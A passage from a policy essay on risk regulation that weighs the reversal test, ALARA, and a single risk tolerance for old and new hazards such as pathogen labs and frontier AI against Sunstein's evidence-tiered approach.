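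The official might reply that changing any rule is disruptive. Bostrom and Ord's second version of the test addresses this. Suppose a new training method would raise the risk to one in a million, and developers add an expensive safeguard that keeps it at one in 100 million. Later they abandon the method, and the safeguard lowers the risk to one in 10 billion. If the official would keep paying for the safeguard, she seems to prefer the tighter limit and to have objected only to the disruption of adopting it.

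The test cannot detect every bad rule. A radiation inspector who applies the ALARA rule without a stopping point passes easily, because he never claims that the present dose is best. But he may demand precautions that cost far more than they are worth. The test also cannot detect new-risk bias, because it compares two limits for the same hazard, not the limits for an old hazard and a new one.

### One tolerance for hazards of the same scale

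A government could instead set one tolerance for all hazards of the same scale, whatever their age, and demand more evidence for those it knows less about. An AI model and a virus laboratory that could each cause a pandemic would face the same limit. The laboratory might show that it meets the limit with a long and well-kept record, while the AI developer would need tests and a detailed safety argument.

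Sunstein also wants the response to depend on the evidence, but under his proposal weak evidence of harm would lead only to more research, stronger evidence to public disclosure, and still stronger evidence to controls. A government that knows almost nothing about a risk would therefore do little, whereas under a single tolerance it would demand a lot from the developer. Sunstein's approach seems better for harms that a government can notice and correct, and a single tolerance for those it can't.

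One objection is that holding old and new risks to the same limit doesn't settle what that limit should be. A limit loose enough to allow all the pathogen research that governments now permit might also allow very dangerous AI. Even a strict limit on each activity does not cap the total risk. If a hundred independent activities each carry a yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million, together they carry a risk of about one in a million.

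Equal limits can also waste money. Suppose a chemical plant can meet the limit at $1 million for each death it prevents, but an old dam can meet it only at $500 million. Spending the money needed for the dam on other precautions would save far more people. Someone who wants equal spending per life saved would allow the dam more risk, and could also claim to be consistent. Differences in benefits can also justify unequal limits. If one of two equally dangerous laboratories is developing a vaccine and the other is repeating old experiments, a government has good reason to accept more risk from the first. Making either exception means giving up the single tolerance, though for reasons unrelated to how old the risk is.

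The demand for evidence could also bring new-risk bias back. Owners of old products may present decades of use as proof of safety, as food companies did with trans fats, even if nobody was looking for the harm. To avoid this, a government would have to check how well anyone had monitored the old hazard, and test it again where the monitoring was poor. That can be expensive, as it was for patients who took colchicine. For frontier AI, the evidence may not exist at any price. Banning a model for lack of evidence would hurt the developer's customers as much as banning it for being new.
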